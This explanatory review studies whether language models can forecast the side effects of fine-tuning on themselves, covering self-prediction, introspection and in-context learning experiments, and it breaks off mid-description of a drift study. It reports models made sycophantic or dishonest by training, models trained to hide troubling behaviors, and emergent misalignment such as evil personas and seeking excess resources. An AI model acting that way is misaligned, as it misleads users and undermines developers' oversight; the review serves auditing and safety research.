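# Can Language Models Forecast How Fine-Tuning Would Change Their Own Behavior?

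## What does it mean for a model to forecast its own fine-tuning?

Developers usually change a language model's behavior by training it further on examples of the behavior they want. This training can also change the model in ways they neither intended nor looked for. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Anthropic in which a business-skills dataset used to train Claude Opus 4.7 was found, after deployment, to have made the model more dishonest. Self-forecasting tries to predict such changes by asking the model how it would behave after training on a given dataset. Anyone with the data and enough computing power can then run the training and check the forecast.

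*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) tests one such case with 1,000 business questions and answers. Each question rests on a flawed premise, and each answer praises that premise ("Absolutely, your instinct is impressive"), then adds mild caveats at most. The advice is subtly bad, because the researchers kept only answers that a monitoring model predicted a safety reviewer would pass. A model that has not trained on this data reads 100 of the examples and estimates the probability that training on the full set would make it more sycophantic, meaning readier to agree with a user than to be accurate. The researchers then train the same model on all 1,000 examples and compare its answers to 200 multiple-choice questions before and after training. In one question, a user proposes putting their life savings into high-risk investments, and one of the four possible replies congratulates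 them. If the model picks such replies clearly more often after training, a high forecast was accurate.

### What fine-tuning changes

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, which turn a text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data, and it changes those weights. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the data consist of prompts paired with responses, and the model learns to reproduce the responses. For a prompt q and a response made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training lowers the quantity

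loss = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

which is large when the model found the tokens of the response improbable. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss; at probability 0.9 it would add only 0.11. Each training step works out in which direction every weight would have to move to bring the loss down, and moves it a little that way.

The formula has no term for sycophancy. The loss depends on the wording of a thousand replies about business, but the same weights also produce the model's replies about medicine or a user's poetry, so fine-tuning may change those too. A change outside the subject of the training data is a side effect.

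Many experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a less compute-intensive form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. A layer that would normally multiply its input x by a weight matrix W₀ instead computes W₀x + BAx, and only A and B change during training. A has r rows and B has r columns, where r, the rank, is small. In a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank of 16 adds about 131,000 trainable weights to the 16.8 million frozen ones, an increase of less than one percent. Chen and colleagues used rank 16 for nearly all the models they trained this way and went through the 1,000 examples three times in batches of 32, for a total of fewer than a hundred updates. The model therefore has to forecast the effect of a short training run that adds relatively few weights.

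In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses instead of imitating set ones. A grader or an automatic check scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Because the model generates these responses during training, and they depend on how it changes along the way, a forecaster can see only the prompts and the scoring rule beforehand. Chen and colleagues and Ye and colleagues both study only SFT.

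A self-forecast is a statement by a model with weights θ about the model it would become after fine-tuning, with weights θ + τ, where τ is the change that fine-tuning makes. The forecasting model does not have τ, and reading the fine-tuning examples in a prompt does not produce it, because prompting does not change the weights. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025), in *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, point out that a model can draw inferences from a fact in its prompt that it fails to draw after standard fine-tuning on the same fact. A model that has read the data may therefore still not know what training on it would do.

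A trained model's report on how it has changed is not a forecast, because that model already has τ. In 2025 researchers were studying such reports as behavioral self-awareness, a model's ability to describe behavior it has learned without having been taught the description. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single LoRA adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible, can induce this ability. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained for it directly. They gave each of several hundred variants of one model a known behavior, then trained one further adapter that, when added to any variant, makes it describe its own behavior. On 56 models trained to hide a troubling behavior, an investigating agent equipped with the adapter identified the behavior 59% of the time, against 53% with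 the next best tool. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to side effects that nobody had deliberately trained in. These methods help developers audit a model that already exists, but they cannot warn them against a training run beforehand, and their success does not show that the model could have predicted the change before training.

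### What a test has to fix

The business-advice case involves three decisions that anyone designing a forecasting test has to make, and tests based on different decisions may measure different skills.

Forecasting tasks differ in what the forecaster sees, which may be all the fine-tuning data, a sample or a description. Chen and colleagues show 100 of the 1,000 rows, along with a definition of the failure, ten of the test questions and the rate at which the target model (the one whose behavior is being forecast) already fails. A description such as "flattering answers to business questions" would be much shorter, but whoever wrote it has already identified the problem in the data, so the forecaster only has to work out the consequences. Chen and colleagues also explain in words how large a change has to be to count, but they withhold the numerical threshold because finding it takes six extra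 fine-tuning runs on the target, which a developer who forecasts to save training runs would not have done.

A forecast can take several forms. A probability suits a precisely stated event and lets the forecaster express doubt. Ye and colleagues use two looser forms. In one, a model reads a dataset and picks the side effect of training on it from a list of behaviors. The list reveals part of the answer because it includes the true effect. In the other, the model writes four guesses in its own words, and a second model judges how closely the best guess matches the behavior under test. This avoids hinting at the answer but is harder to mark fairly, because a forecaster may get no credit for naming a real side effect that nobody measured. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this problem and estimate that it is modest in their data. In a fourth form, the model is given a new question and writes the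 answer it would give after fine-tuning. This forecast is the most detailed of the four, and scoring it requires a measure of similarity between the predicted and actual answers.

The outcome being forecast has to be a difference from the model before fine-tuning, because a model that was equally sycophantic before and after has not become sycophantic through training. Chen and colleagues sample 20 answers to each of the 200 questions before and after fine-tuning, and count a difference as a change only if it meets two conditions. It must be statistically significant across the questions (a one-sided Wilcoxon test at p < 0.05), and it must exceed the same model's drift after fine-tuning on harmless material, for which they used six sets of factual questions and answers on subjects such as astronomy and music theory. The second condition is needed because a shift of half a percentage point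 can be statistically significant with 200 paired questions, and nearly any training will shift a model by about that much. The significance test alone would therefore produce many false findings of misbehavior.

Ye and colleagues use a judging model to score open-ended answers for the behavior. They count a dataset as having an effect when the trained model's average score is above the 95% confidence interval for the untrained model's average. This rule guards against chance variation in sampling but not against the drift that harmless training causes, and a run could count as a change under this rule but not under Chen and colleagues' rule. The multiple-choice format is also limited because, as Chen and colleagues say, picking a flattering reply from four options is only a proxy for flattering someone in conversation.

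### Scoring five forecasts by hand

Suppose a model estimates the probability that sycophancy will rise in each of five fine-tuning runs, and sycophancy then rises in two of them.

| Run | Forecast | Did sycophancy rise? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | yes (1) | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.6 | no (0) | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.5 | yes (1) | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.3 | no (0) | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.1 | no (0) | 0.01 |

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, here 0.75 / 5 = 0.15. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. A forecaster that answers 0.5 every time scores 0.25 whatever the outcomes.

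AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the forecasts. It is the probability that a randomly chosen run in which the effect occurred has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen run in which it did not. If the effect occurred in runs 1 and 3 but not in runs 2, 4 and 5, there are six pairs to compare. Run 1 has a higher forecast than runs 2, 4 and 5, while run 3 has a higher forecast than runs 4 and 5 but a lower one than run 2. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. Ties count as half, so a forecaster that gives every run the same number gets 0.5, the chance level. A value below 0.5 means the forecasts tend to be in the wrong order.

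The same forecasts can do well on AUROC and badly on the Brier score. If we divide all five forecasts by ten, so that they run from 0.08 down to 0.01, their order is the same and the AUROC remains 0.83. But the Brier score rises to 0.35, worse than answering 0.5 throughout, because the model now gives very low probabilities to two things that happened. These forecasts are still good enough for a developer who only wants to know which of several datasets to inspect first, but not for one who has to decide whether a given run is safe enough.

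Chance level also depends on how common the outcome is. In the test set of Chen and colleagues, about 22% of cases show the effect, so answering 0.22 every time gives a Brier score of about 0.17. A score of 0.20 on that test is therefore worse than a constant answer, even though it is better than 0.25. Plain accuracy is misleading for the same reason, since always answering "no change" is right 78% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore compute accuracy on a resampled set in which half the cases show the effect. When the forecaster chooses from a list, chance is one divided by the number of options. Free-text forecasts have no such fixed chance level, but a forecaster who always guesses "more sycophantic" will still sometimes be right.

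### Two comparisons

If a model forecasts its own fine-tuning with an AUROC of 0.7, self-knowledge is one possible explanation, but there are more mundane ones.

A model that correctly forecasts the effects of its own fine-tuning may not have used the training data. Some failures appear after fine-tuning more often than others, almost regardless of the training examples, so a forecaster can do fairly well by knowing which failures are common. On AlignmentForecastBench, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, a forecaster that assigns each failure its average frequency in earlier runs reaches an AUROC of 0.713 without reading any training examples. Among cases that concern the same failure, it gives every case the same forecast, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. A self-forecast is therefore evidence that the model understood something about the dataset only if it beats the base rate, which is the frequency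 of the outcome across comparable runs.

A model may forecast the effects of its own fine-tuning correctly just by reading the data well, as any competent reader would. A self-forecast would be special if it drew on privileged access, meaning knowledge that a model has of itself and that an equally capable outsider with the same evidence would lack. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) say that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less. They give the example of a sleeper whose temperature is taken by an experimenter. On waking, the sleeper reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever. The report is true and about the sleeper, but it doesn't involve privileged access, because anyone in the room could have read the same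 thermometer.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) shows why this second comparison matters, although it studies models' present behavior rather than the effects of fine-tuning. Blandfort and Pawar asked twelve models how often they would do things such as drop a correct answer when a user objects, then compared the replies with measured rates. When the models could see the exact test items, their predictions about themselves correlated with their behavior at +0.24. The same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave a slightly higher correlation, +0.28, and a model's answers fitted its own behavior only 0.02 better than they fitted other models' behavior. This suggests that the models mostly had a fair idea of how AI assistants behave, with little knowledge specific to themselves.

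An outside predictor, meaning any forecaster other than the target model, should be about as capable as the target for the comparison to work. A stronger outsider may win through general skill and so hide whatever access the target has, a difficulty that Chen and colleagues note in their own comparison; against a weaker one, the target may win for reasons that have nothing to do with itself. Exact matches are hard to find. Cross-prediction gets round this by running the test in both directions, as Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, did for models' present behavior. Models A and B each forecast the fine-tuning of A and the fine-tuning of B, from the same data. With invented AUROCs, privileged access would look like this:

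| | Fine-tuning of A | Fine-tuning of B |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecasts by A** | **0.70** | 0.62 |
| **Forecasts by B** | 0.60 | **0.68** |

The numbers to compare stand in the same column, since they concern the same runs. A forecasts A better than B does, and B forecasts B better than A does. Now suppose that A is simply the better forecaster:

| | Fine-tuning of A | Fine-tuning of B |
|---|---|---|
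| **Forecasts by A** | **0.72** | 0.70 |
| **Forecasts by B** | 0.60 | **0.58** |

A's self-advantage of 0.12 in the second table doesn't show self-knowledge, because A also forecasts B better than B does. A test that covered only the fine-tuning of A would miss this. The bonus for forecasting oneself can be estimated by adding the two self-forecast scores, subtracting the two cross-forecast scores and halving the result. If each score is roughly the sum of the forecaster's skill, the ease of the target and any such bonus, then skill and ease cancel and only the bonus remains. It is 0.08 in the first table and zero in the second.

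Real scores are noisier than invented ones. With the 426 test cases of Chen and colleagues, the standard error of a single AUROC is close to 0.03, so a bonus of 0.02 would be too small to detect. What "the same evidence" includes is also open to some argument. Model A's earlier training data may have included published facts about A, and B should then have them too. The case is harder if an outsider can query A. If A's forecast comes from how its answers shift once the examples are in its prompt, the outsider can put the same examples into A's prompt, observe the same shift and make the same forecast with about the same compute. Under Song and colleagues' definition, that would not be privileged access, even if the real scores matched the first table exactly.

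## Could a model know things about itself that help it forecast?

There is a plausible argument that a model should forecast the effects of its own fine-tuning better than an outsider does. The runs in these tests are short, so much of the model's behavior will stay the same. How much a dataset changes a model also depends on the model's existing dispositions, meaning what it tends to do in a given kind of situation. A thousand examples of praise for bad business plans will change a model that usually objects to such plans much more than one that already praises them. An outsider has to infer these dispositions from samples of the model's answers or from knowledge of similar models. They are built into the model's own weights, so if the model can consult them when asked, it starts with information that the outsider has to infer.

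Self-knowledge can improve a model's forecast only if models differ in how they respond to the same data. Otherwise, a forecast about models in general would be just as good. The model also has to be able to report its dispositions, and it may have some it can't report, just as people have accents they can't describe. Researchers have tested this ability fairly thoroughly, but nearly always on a model's present behavior.

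### Predicting one's own answers

The idea comes from experiments that Binder and colleagues published in October 2024. They gave a model an ordinary prompt, such as a list of three countries to continue, and recorded its answer. In a separate conversation, they quoted the prompt and asked what the second character of the model's response would be. If the model had continued the list with "Togo", the correct prediction was "o". They also asked whether the model would answer with an even number, or choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. They asked for a property of the answer because a model could answer "what would you say to this?" by just responding to the prompt. The model also had to reply without written reasoning, so it could not draft an answer and inspect it.

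Without special training, models predicted their own behavior poorly. Binder and colleagues measured 32.6% accuracy for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 26.4% for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and 16.3% for the older GPT-3.5, roughly what each would have scored by always naming the most common answer to that type of question. Most untrained models' predictions did not match their own answers notably better than they matched other models' answers. GPT-4o and Llama were partial exceptions, but only GPT-4o beat the most-common-answer baseline, by a small margin.

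The well-known result appears after training. The researchers fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 questions about its own behavior, drawn from six datasets, and tested it on six others. Accuracy rose to 49.4% for GPT-4o, 48.5% for Llama and 37.3% for GPT-3.5. Part of this rise has a dull explanation, since untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions and the scoring counted a refusal as a wrong prediction. The comparison between models is more informative. Binder and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behavior, and Llama on examples of GPT-4o's:

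| | Llama 70B's behavior | GPT-4o's behavior |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictions by Llama 70B** | **48.5%** | 36.6% |
| **Predictions by GPT-4o** | 31.8% | **49.4%** |

This is the pattern that privileged access would produce, and the advantage for self-prediction was about 15 percentage points. More data did not close the gap. When Binder and colleagues varied the amount, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. For GPT-3.5, the advantage for self-prediction was only 0.8 points.

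After training, Llama's predictions also came to reflect how often it would give each of several answers, even though the training data gave only the most likely answer to each question. In a test on the second letter of animal names, the average gap between predicted and actual probabilities fell from 23.0 to 8.7 points, compared with 21.3 after cross-prediction training.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a trained model simulates itself by computing, in a single pass through the network, the answer it would give and then the property it was asked about. This would explain where the method failed. Models could not beat the baseline when asked for the sentiment of a movie review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of their response, all of which depend on text too long to compute in one pass. They were also no better than another model at predicting whether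 they would abandon an answer when a user asks "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. Abandoning an answer in this way is a form of sycophancy, so this test is closer than the others to what a developer would want to forecast.

The successes also look more modest if self-simulation explains them. A trained model may simply have learned to treat "what would be the second letter of your answer?" as "what is the second letter of the answer?" It would then predict its own behavior correctly because it produces the answer itself, while another model doing the same would produce a different answer. This is still a kind of privileged access, but it works only if the network making the prediction is also the network that will answer.

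### Predicting oneself after a change

Binder and colleagues also ran an experiment in which fine-tuning changed a model's behavior, but it did not test forecasting because the model made its predictions after the change. They started with a copy of GPT-4o that they had already trained to predict itself. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers that a different model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had given to ordinary prompts. This second dataset contained no questions about what GPT-4o would say. The fine-tuning also changed GPT-4o's answers to some prompts outside the dataset. The researchers selected those prompts, asked the changed model to predict properties of its answers to them, and compared the predictions with its answers from before and after this fine-tuning.

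The predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time. GPT-4's results were similarly clear, and GPT-3.5's were weak. Fine-tuning can make a model's answers less varied and therefore easier to guess, so Binder and colleagues repeated the GPT-4o comparison on a subset of prompts that evened out this difference, and the result held. But with many more than 1,000 examples, models began to lose their skill at self-prediction altogether.

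GPT-4o made these predictions after the 1,000 examples had changed its weights, so they were not forecasts. To test forecasting, the researchers would have had to show Claude's answers to GPT-4o before fine-tuning and ask how it would respond after training on them, which they did not do. Self-simulation would probably have misled the model in that test, because it would have produced the model's current answers, which fine-tuning later replaced on these prompts.

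### From single answers to tendencies

Developers usually want to know how often a model flatters, lies or breaks rules across many situations, not what the second letter of a reply will be. The September 2026 comparison by Blandfort and Pawar, described earlier, covers such rates in nine behavioral evaluations. Each evaluation is split into conditions (in the sycophancy evaluation, one academic subject per condition), and the correlations show how well a model's estimates track its measured rates across conditions.

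When models had only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves correlated with their measured behavior at +0.04. The correlation rose to +0.19 when they could see their own measured rates in other conditions. But Claude Sonnet 4, as an outside analyst with the same record, reached +0.28, so the models had no special skill at reading their own history. The average of other models' predictions about themselves correlated with the target model's behavior at +0.35, better than the target's own predictions did even when it could see the exact test items. The best predictor was the average measured behavior of the other models, which correlated with the target's behavior at +0.53.

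These results would mean little if all models behaved alike, since a model would then have no distinctive behavior to predict. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the individual model. The share was about 4% for which academic subjects a model finds hard, but up to about 97% for whether it follows company policy while acting as an agent. The policy tests therefore involved plenty of distinctive behavior, but the models saw only the opening of each long interaction, which may explain some of their failure there.

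Asking models about "you" instead of a generic AI agent did lower their estimates by 0.15 on evaluations where a high rate is harmful. This bias is a problem when looking for bad side effects, because it could lead models to underestimate them. Newer and larger models were not detectably better at describing themselves from a description alone. The difference was +0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.12 to +0.17), so a modest improvement remains possible.

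Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, report more favorable evidence. They gave models four tasks totaling 796 items, without training them in self-prediction. In one, a model had to predict a specified word in its response, from the first to the tenth. In another, it had to predict without reasoning which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning at length. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). This goes further than Binder and colleagues' 2024 results for models without such training, perhaps because newer models are better at predicting themselves. However, it is a single pooled comparison, and one of the four tasks was so easy that nearly every model scored above 90%. The tasks also concern individual prompts, so the result doesn't contradict Blandfort and Pawar's finding about rates.

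The dilemma task does require a model to look ahead. GPT-5.2's immediate predictions of what it would choose after reasoning were closer to those choices than its immediate answers to the dilemmas were. But the same weights produced both the prediction and the choice, so this result doesn't show that a model can forecast the effects of fine-tuning.

Predicting the effect of a hypothetical change looks more like forecasting fine-tuning. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer. In one example, they added a short misleading statement to a grade-school math problem whose answer is 623. GPT-5.5 then answered 622 in nine of ten trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten. When asked separately whether the edit would change their answer, both predicted it would not.

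The full benchmark, published in August 2026, has nine kinds of question. Besides predicting the effect of an edit, models estimate how often a feature will appear in their output, or write an edit that would change their own answer. Zeng and colleagues subtract the score of a simple rule based only on the overall distribution of the model's behavior, so a skill score of zero means the model did no better than that rule. Across 18 models, skill was above zero but far from the maximum, and the ranking did not follow general capability. Some small and mid-sized models showed more skill than stronger ones at predicting whether an edit would change the answer.

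Models often mispredict the effect of an edit to a prompt, even though this should be easier than predicting the effect of fine-tuning. The model can read the edited prompt, and the same network makes the prediction and answers the prompt.

### Training a model to describe itself

Binder and colleagues found a clear self-advantage only after training, so untrained models may do poorly because they haven't been taught the task. Zeng and colleagues tried teaching it with reinforcement learning, using questions built from roughly 100 public datasets. This improved overall skill in all three models they trained: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. But when trained models also predicted each other, they showed no consistent advantage in predicting themselves. Qwen could predict Llama's behavior better than Llama did, which would be expected if Qwen were simply the better predictor. Qwen and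 GPT-OSS did each show a self-advantage when estimating how likely an edit was to change an answer. The researchers conclude that success depends at least as much on a model's general capability as on whether it is predicting itself.

Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder and colleagues' style of training on newer models and got the same large gains on single prompts. For instance, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on questions about its next response rose from 45.8% to 73.6%. But its descriptions of its own tendencies barely improved, with the correlation rising from +0.18 to +0.19. Three other models showed the same pattern. Predicting its answer to a particular prompt and knowing how it generally behaves therefore seem to be separate abilities for a model, and training the first does little to improve the second.

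When Blandfort and Pawar instead trained models on records of how often the models answered yes, the models learned to predict those rates, but the training also changed the rates, by an average of 0.05 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.27 for Llama. A model trained this way may then describe its old behavior instead of its new behavior. Blandfort and Pawar say this partly happened to Llama, but their results table seems to conflict with that. As labelled, it shows that Llama's predictions correlate more strongly with its new behavior (0.93) than with its old behavior (0.74).

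Training can also make a model easier to predict from outside. On a test of whether a model's decisions vary with people's demographic details, Gemma's self-reports improved by 0.41 after training on its own rates. But a predictor that only averaged the behavior of other models improved by 0.12 on the same test, because Gemma had become more like them. The remaining 0.29 is the gain in self-knowledge. For Llama, trained in the style of Binder and colleagues, the same correction left none of the apparent gain. Training a model to improve its self-knowledge, in the hope of better forecasts, raises the same difficulty because it also changes the model that the forecasts are about.

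A model's self-descriptions can sometimes keep up with such changes. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (June 2026) showed this in *Introspective Coupling*, using Qwen3-8B and multiple-choice questions that included a hint such as "Hint: A". They recorded how the model's answer changed when they removed the hint, and trained the model to describe this in words. A second term in the training loss pulled its ordinary answers towards those of the original model. The answers still drifted somewhat, so on some test questions, a correct explanation of the original model's behavior was wrong for the trained model. In 79% of these cases, the trained model's explanation matched its current behavior, even though it had been trained only on explanations of its original behavior. The figure was 82% for moral judgments of stories from Reddit and 63% for decisions to refuse a request. Without the second loss term,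 the explanations matched the original model's behavior better than the trained model's.

Guo and colleagues also looked for a mechanism by copying internal activations from one question's run into another's and measuring how this changed the model's answer and its explanation. The two changes had a correlation of 0.89, against 0.53 in the model trained without the second loss term. This is fairly good evidence that the explanation reuses some of the computation that produces the answer, which is why it can change along with the answer.

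The conditions for this coupling are less clear. In one experiment, the researchers regenerated the training explanations at every step, and coupling appeared only if at least about 70% of them agreed with the model's current behavior. Yet coupling also appeared when they trained Qwen entirely on explanations of Llama 3.1 8B, which initially agreed with explanations of Qwen on only 53% of examples. Varying the learning rate gave further evidence that coupling depends on more than agreement.

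Guo and colleagues' last experiments are the closest to ordinary fine-tuning. Alongside the explanation training, they trained models on other data, such as warm, empathetic dialogue that makes a model more sycophantic. The models' explanations changed to match their new behavior, even without new explanations to learn from, and the researchers propose using this to monitor unintended changes during training. As with Binder and colleagues' changed GPT-4o, the models were describing a change that was already in their weights.

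One control gives a hint of what a model knows about a version of itself with further training. Guo and colleagues taught a model answers to nonsense questions in invented words, which it could not have known beforehand. The model then explained its behavior on these questions with 90.5% accuracy. A sibling model with the same starting weights and explanation training, but none of the nonsense data, explained the first model's behavior only at chance level. The sibling could hardly have done better, since it had not seen the data and nobody had asked it for a forecast. Still, its skill at explaining its own behavior did not help it explain what the first model had learned.

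### From present dispositions to future ones

The argument for a self-advantage needs one more step than these experiments test. Let b(θ, x) be the log-odds that a model with weights θ gives a flattering reply to question x, so that 0 means a 50% chance and larger numbers mean a higher one. Knowing its present dispositions would tell the model b(θ, x), but a forecast of fine-tuning concerns b(θ + τ, x). In the simplest form of training, one small step on a training example z changes the log-odds by approximately

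Δb ≈ −η ∇b(θ, x) · ∇loss(θ, z),

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The gradient ∇loss(θ, z) lists how much the loss on the training example would change with each weight, and ∇b(θ, x) does the same for the flattering reply to question x. The dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Flattery on question x therefore increases if the weight changes that make the training response more likely also make the flattering reply more likely. A full run adds up many such steps, and each one starts from the weights that the previous step produced.

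Knowledge of its present dispositions helps a model with part of this. It gives the model the starting value of b and some idea of how strongly the training data will affect it, because training on a response the model would have given anyway produces little loss and little change. Side effects depend on how far the two lists overlap, which this knowledge does not reveal.

Two hypothetical models, A and B, both flatter users in 10% of replies about business and 10% of replies about health. In model A, flattery on each subject depends on the sum of two weights, one shared by all subjects and one specific to that subject. Model B has only the subject-specific weights. Suppose we train both on flattering business replies until they flatter users in 69% of replies about business, a rise of 3 in log-odds. In model A, half of the rise comes from the shared weight, so the log-odds for health go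 up by 1.5 and flattery about health reaches 33%. In model B, flattery about health stays at 10%. The two models behaved identically on both subjects before training, so model A could not have worked out which of the two it was from its own behavior, even if it knew that behavior perfectly.

To forecast the side effect, model A would need to know which of its weights affect its behavior in both areas. It would also need to know how training on the particular dataset would change those weights, and how the changes would add up under the chosen learning rate and number of steps. Naphade and colleagues similarly distinguish a model's knowledge of its policy, meaning what it would do in a given situation, from knowledge of the parameters that produce the policy. They tested only knowledge of the policy, partly because they think even large models have very limited knowledge of their parameters.

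Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize a reason to expect this difficulty. The network must compute its next answer to give it, so training only has to teach the model to report something it already computes. A tendency across many situations may not be represented in any single pass, because it exists only in how the weights respond across those situations. The effect of a weight update would be even harder to report, since the network doesn't compute gradients when it answers a prompt. An outsider with a copy of the weights and the training data can compute the gradients directly, and so may have better access to this information than the model does.

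The model could still forecast the effects of fine-tuning indirectly. Its training data may include reports of how similar models responded to fine-tuning, but an outsider can read the same reports. The model can also answer with the fine-tuning examples in its prompt, which would help to the extent that examples in a prompt change its answers in the same way as training on them.

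## Can reading training examples in the prompt stand in for training on them?

A researcher can forecast the effect of fine-tuning by putting training examples in the model's prompt and measuring how its answers change, instead of asking the model to predict the change. For instance, the researcher could take a hundred of the thousand flattering business replies from the earlier example, present them in the prompt as earlier exchanges, add a question about a user's poem, and check whether the answer is flattering. If 30% of such answers are flattering, compared with 10% without the examples, the forecast is that fine-tuning would raise the rate of flattery by 20 percentage points.

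Replacing training with examples in the prompt relies on in-context learning (ICL), in which those examples change the model's answers. ICL and SFT can both teach a model the same task, so ICL might approximate SFT. But ICL can forecast the side effects of SFT only if the two also produce similar answers to questions unlike the examples.

### Why the two might agree

One theoretical account treats ICL as a hidden form of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights during training. It is easiest to see in a tiny model that predicts a number y from a list of inputs x as w · x, with all its weights w starting at zero. One training step on half the squared error, with learning rate η, gives

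w = η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for a new input x is η Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ · x).

A simplified form of attention, which a language model uses to draw on earlier parts of its prompt, can compute the same sum. It compares x with each earlier input and adds up the earlier outputs, weighting each by how well its input matches x. The network then gives the same answer as the trained model, with no change to its weights. In a large model, however, fine-tuning also changes the layers that compute the representations being compared, and a prompt cannot change those layers.

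Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, note that such accounts may not carry over to larger models trained on natural text. They compared in-context learning and fine-tuning on a small task, with the same examples in the same order. Llama 3 8B had to sort pairs of whole numbers below 100 into two classes with meaningless labels, "Baz" and "Rud". With up to 200 examples per class, it reached similar accuracy on new pairs whether it read the examples in its prompt or was fine-tuned on them.

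The prompted and fine-tuned models made different mistakes. The prompted model was more inclined to label pairs by which number was larger, a tendency that Confavreux and colleagues trace to its original training. When the examples strictly alternated between the classes, it ignored the numbers and gave every new pair the next label in the pattern. In the fine-tuned model, the middle layers grouped inputs by label and lost much of the other detail, which the prompted model kept. So even when prompting with examples matches fine-tuning on the task itself, it may not match it in other ways.

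ICL can also overstate how well the trained model will generalize. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave models the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, then tested them on reversed relations and simple deductions. In a reversal, for instance, a model learns that Ann is Bob's mother and is asked who Ann's child is. Models generalized more flexibly from the prompt overall, although fine-tuned models managed some reversals when the facts belonged to a larger structure of knowledge. For side effects, the more worrying error is missing a change that training produces but the prompt does not.

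### Emergent misalignment in context

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that appears after training on data with a narrow flaw, such as computer code with security holes. Training is not always necessary, since a paper by Afonin and others, cited by Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reports broad misalignment from narrow examples in a prompt alone. Some researchers cite emergent misalignment as a case where reading examples fails to stand in for training, because in 2025 experiments it appeared when models trained on insecure code but not when they read the same kind of code in a prompt.

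Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured a related effect in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*. They put up to 32 questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life in a model's prompt, each harmless on its own, such as his birthplace in Austria or his taste in music. They then asked the model who it was and scored its answers to unrelated questions from 0 to 100 for alignment. Llama 3.3 70B started to identify as Hitler at about six facts and did so almost every time by 15. Its score on a full set of emergent-misalignment questions fell from about 91 to about 68. For the five main questions, the write-up reports a fall from about 92 to 53 in one place but a final level of 20 to 30 in another.

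GPT-4.1 adopted the identity about 90% of the time, but its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80. Examples based on the Terminator films affected it much more. A single example evoking the killer robot from the 1984 film produced evil responses about 44% of the time, and more examples raised the rate to between 70% and 79%. Llama reached about 30% after 32 examples.

The method failed on lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, all taken from earlier work on surprising effects of fine-tuning. Even 90 examples in the prompt produced essentially no change of persona. Berczi and colleagues suggest that examples in a prompt change the persona only when they point to a character who was well represented in the model's original training. If so, the method works best when a careful reader could also identify the character from the data, which is when a forecast is least needed.

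Even when prompting and fine-tuning produce a behavior at the same rate, they may do so for different reasons. A commenter who gave Llama 15 of the Hitler facts in a prompt found that it often treated them as a puzzle about someone else. The researchers replied that prompted personas are largely role-play, and that their early experiments suggest this is less true of fine-tuned personas.

Fine-tuning and prompting can also cause misbehavior on different questions. Li and colleagues fine-tuned four models on insecure code and separately put eight demonstrations of evil answers in the original models' prompts. On a scale of 0 to 100, average evilness was 28 after fine-tuning and 17 with the demonstrations. The researchers also measured each test question's distance from the average training example in the original model's internal representations. The fine-tuned models tended to behave worse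 on questions closer to the training data, with an average correlation between distance and evilness of −0.75. With demonstrations in the prompt, the models tended to behave worse on questions farther away, with an average correlation of +0.43, though it was near zero for one model. A prompt can therefore produce considerable misbehavior without showing which questions will elicit it after fine-tuning. The study doesn't test the forecasting method, however, because the demonstrations were evil answers to general questions rather than samples of the insecure code.

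### The same data in both places

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, comes closer to a direct test. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions with subtly harmful answers. In a separate experiment, Kaplan put 100 exchanges from the same set in the unmodified model's prompt, written as if the model had given the answers itself. The test questions were unrelated to medicine, such as whether the model would take more access or resources than its task required.

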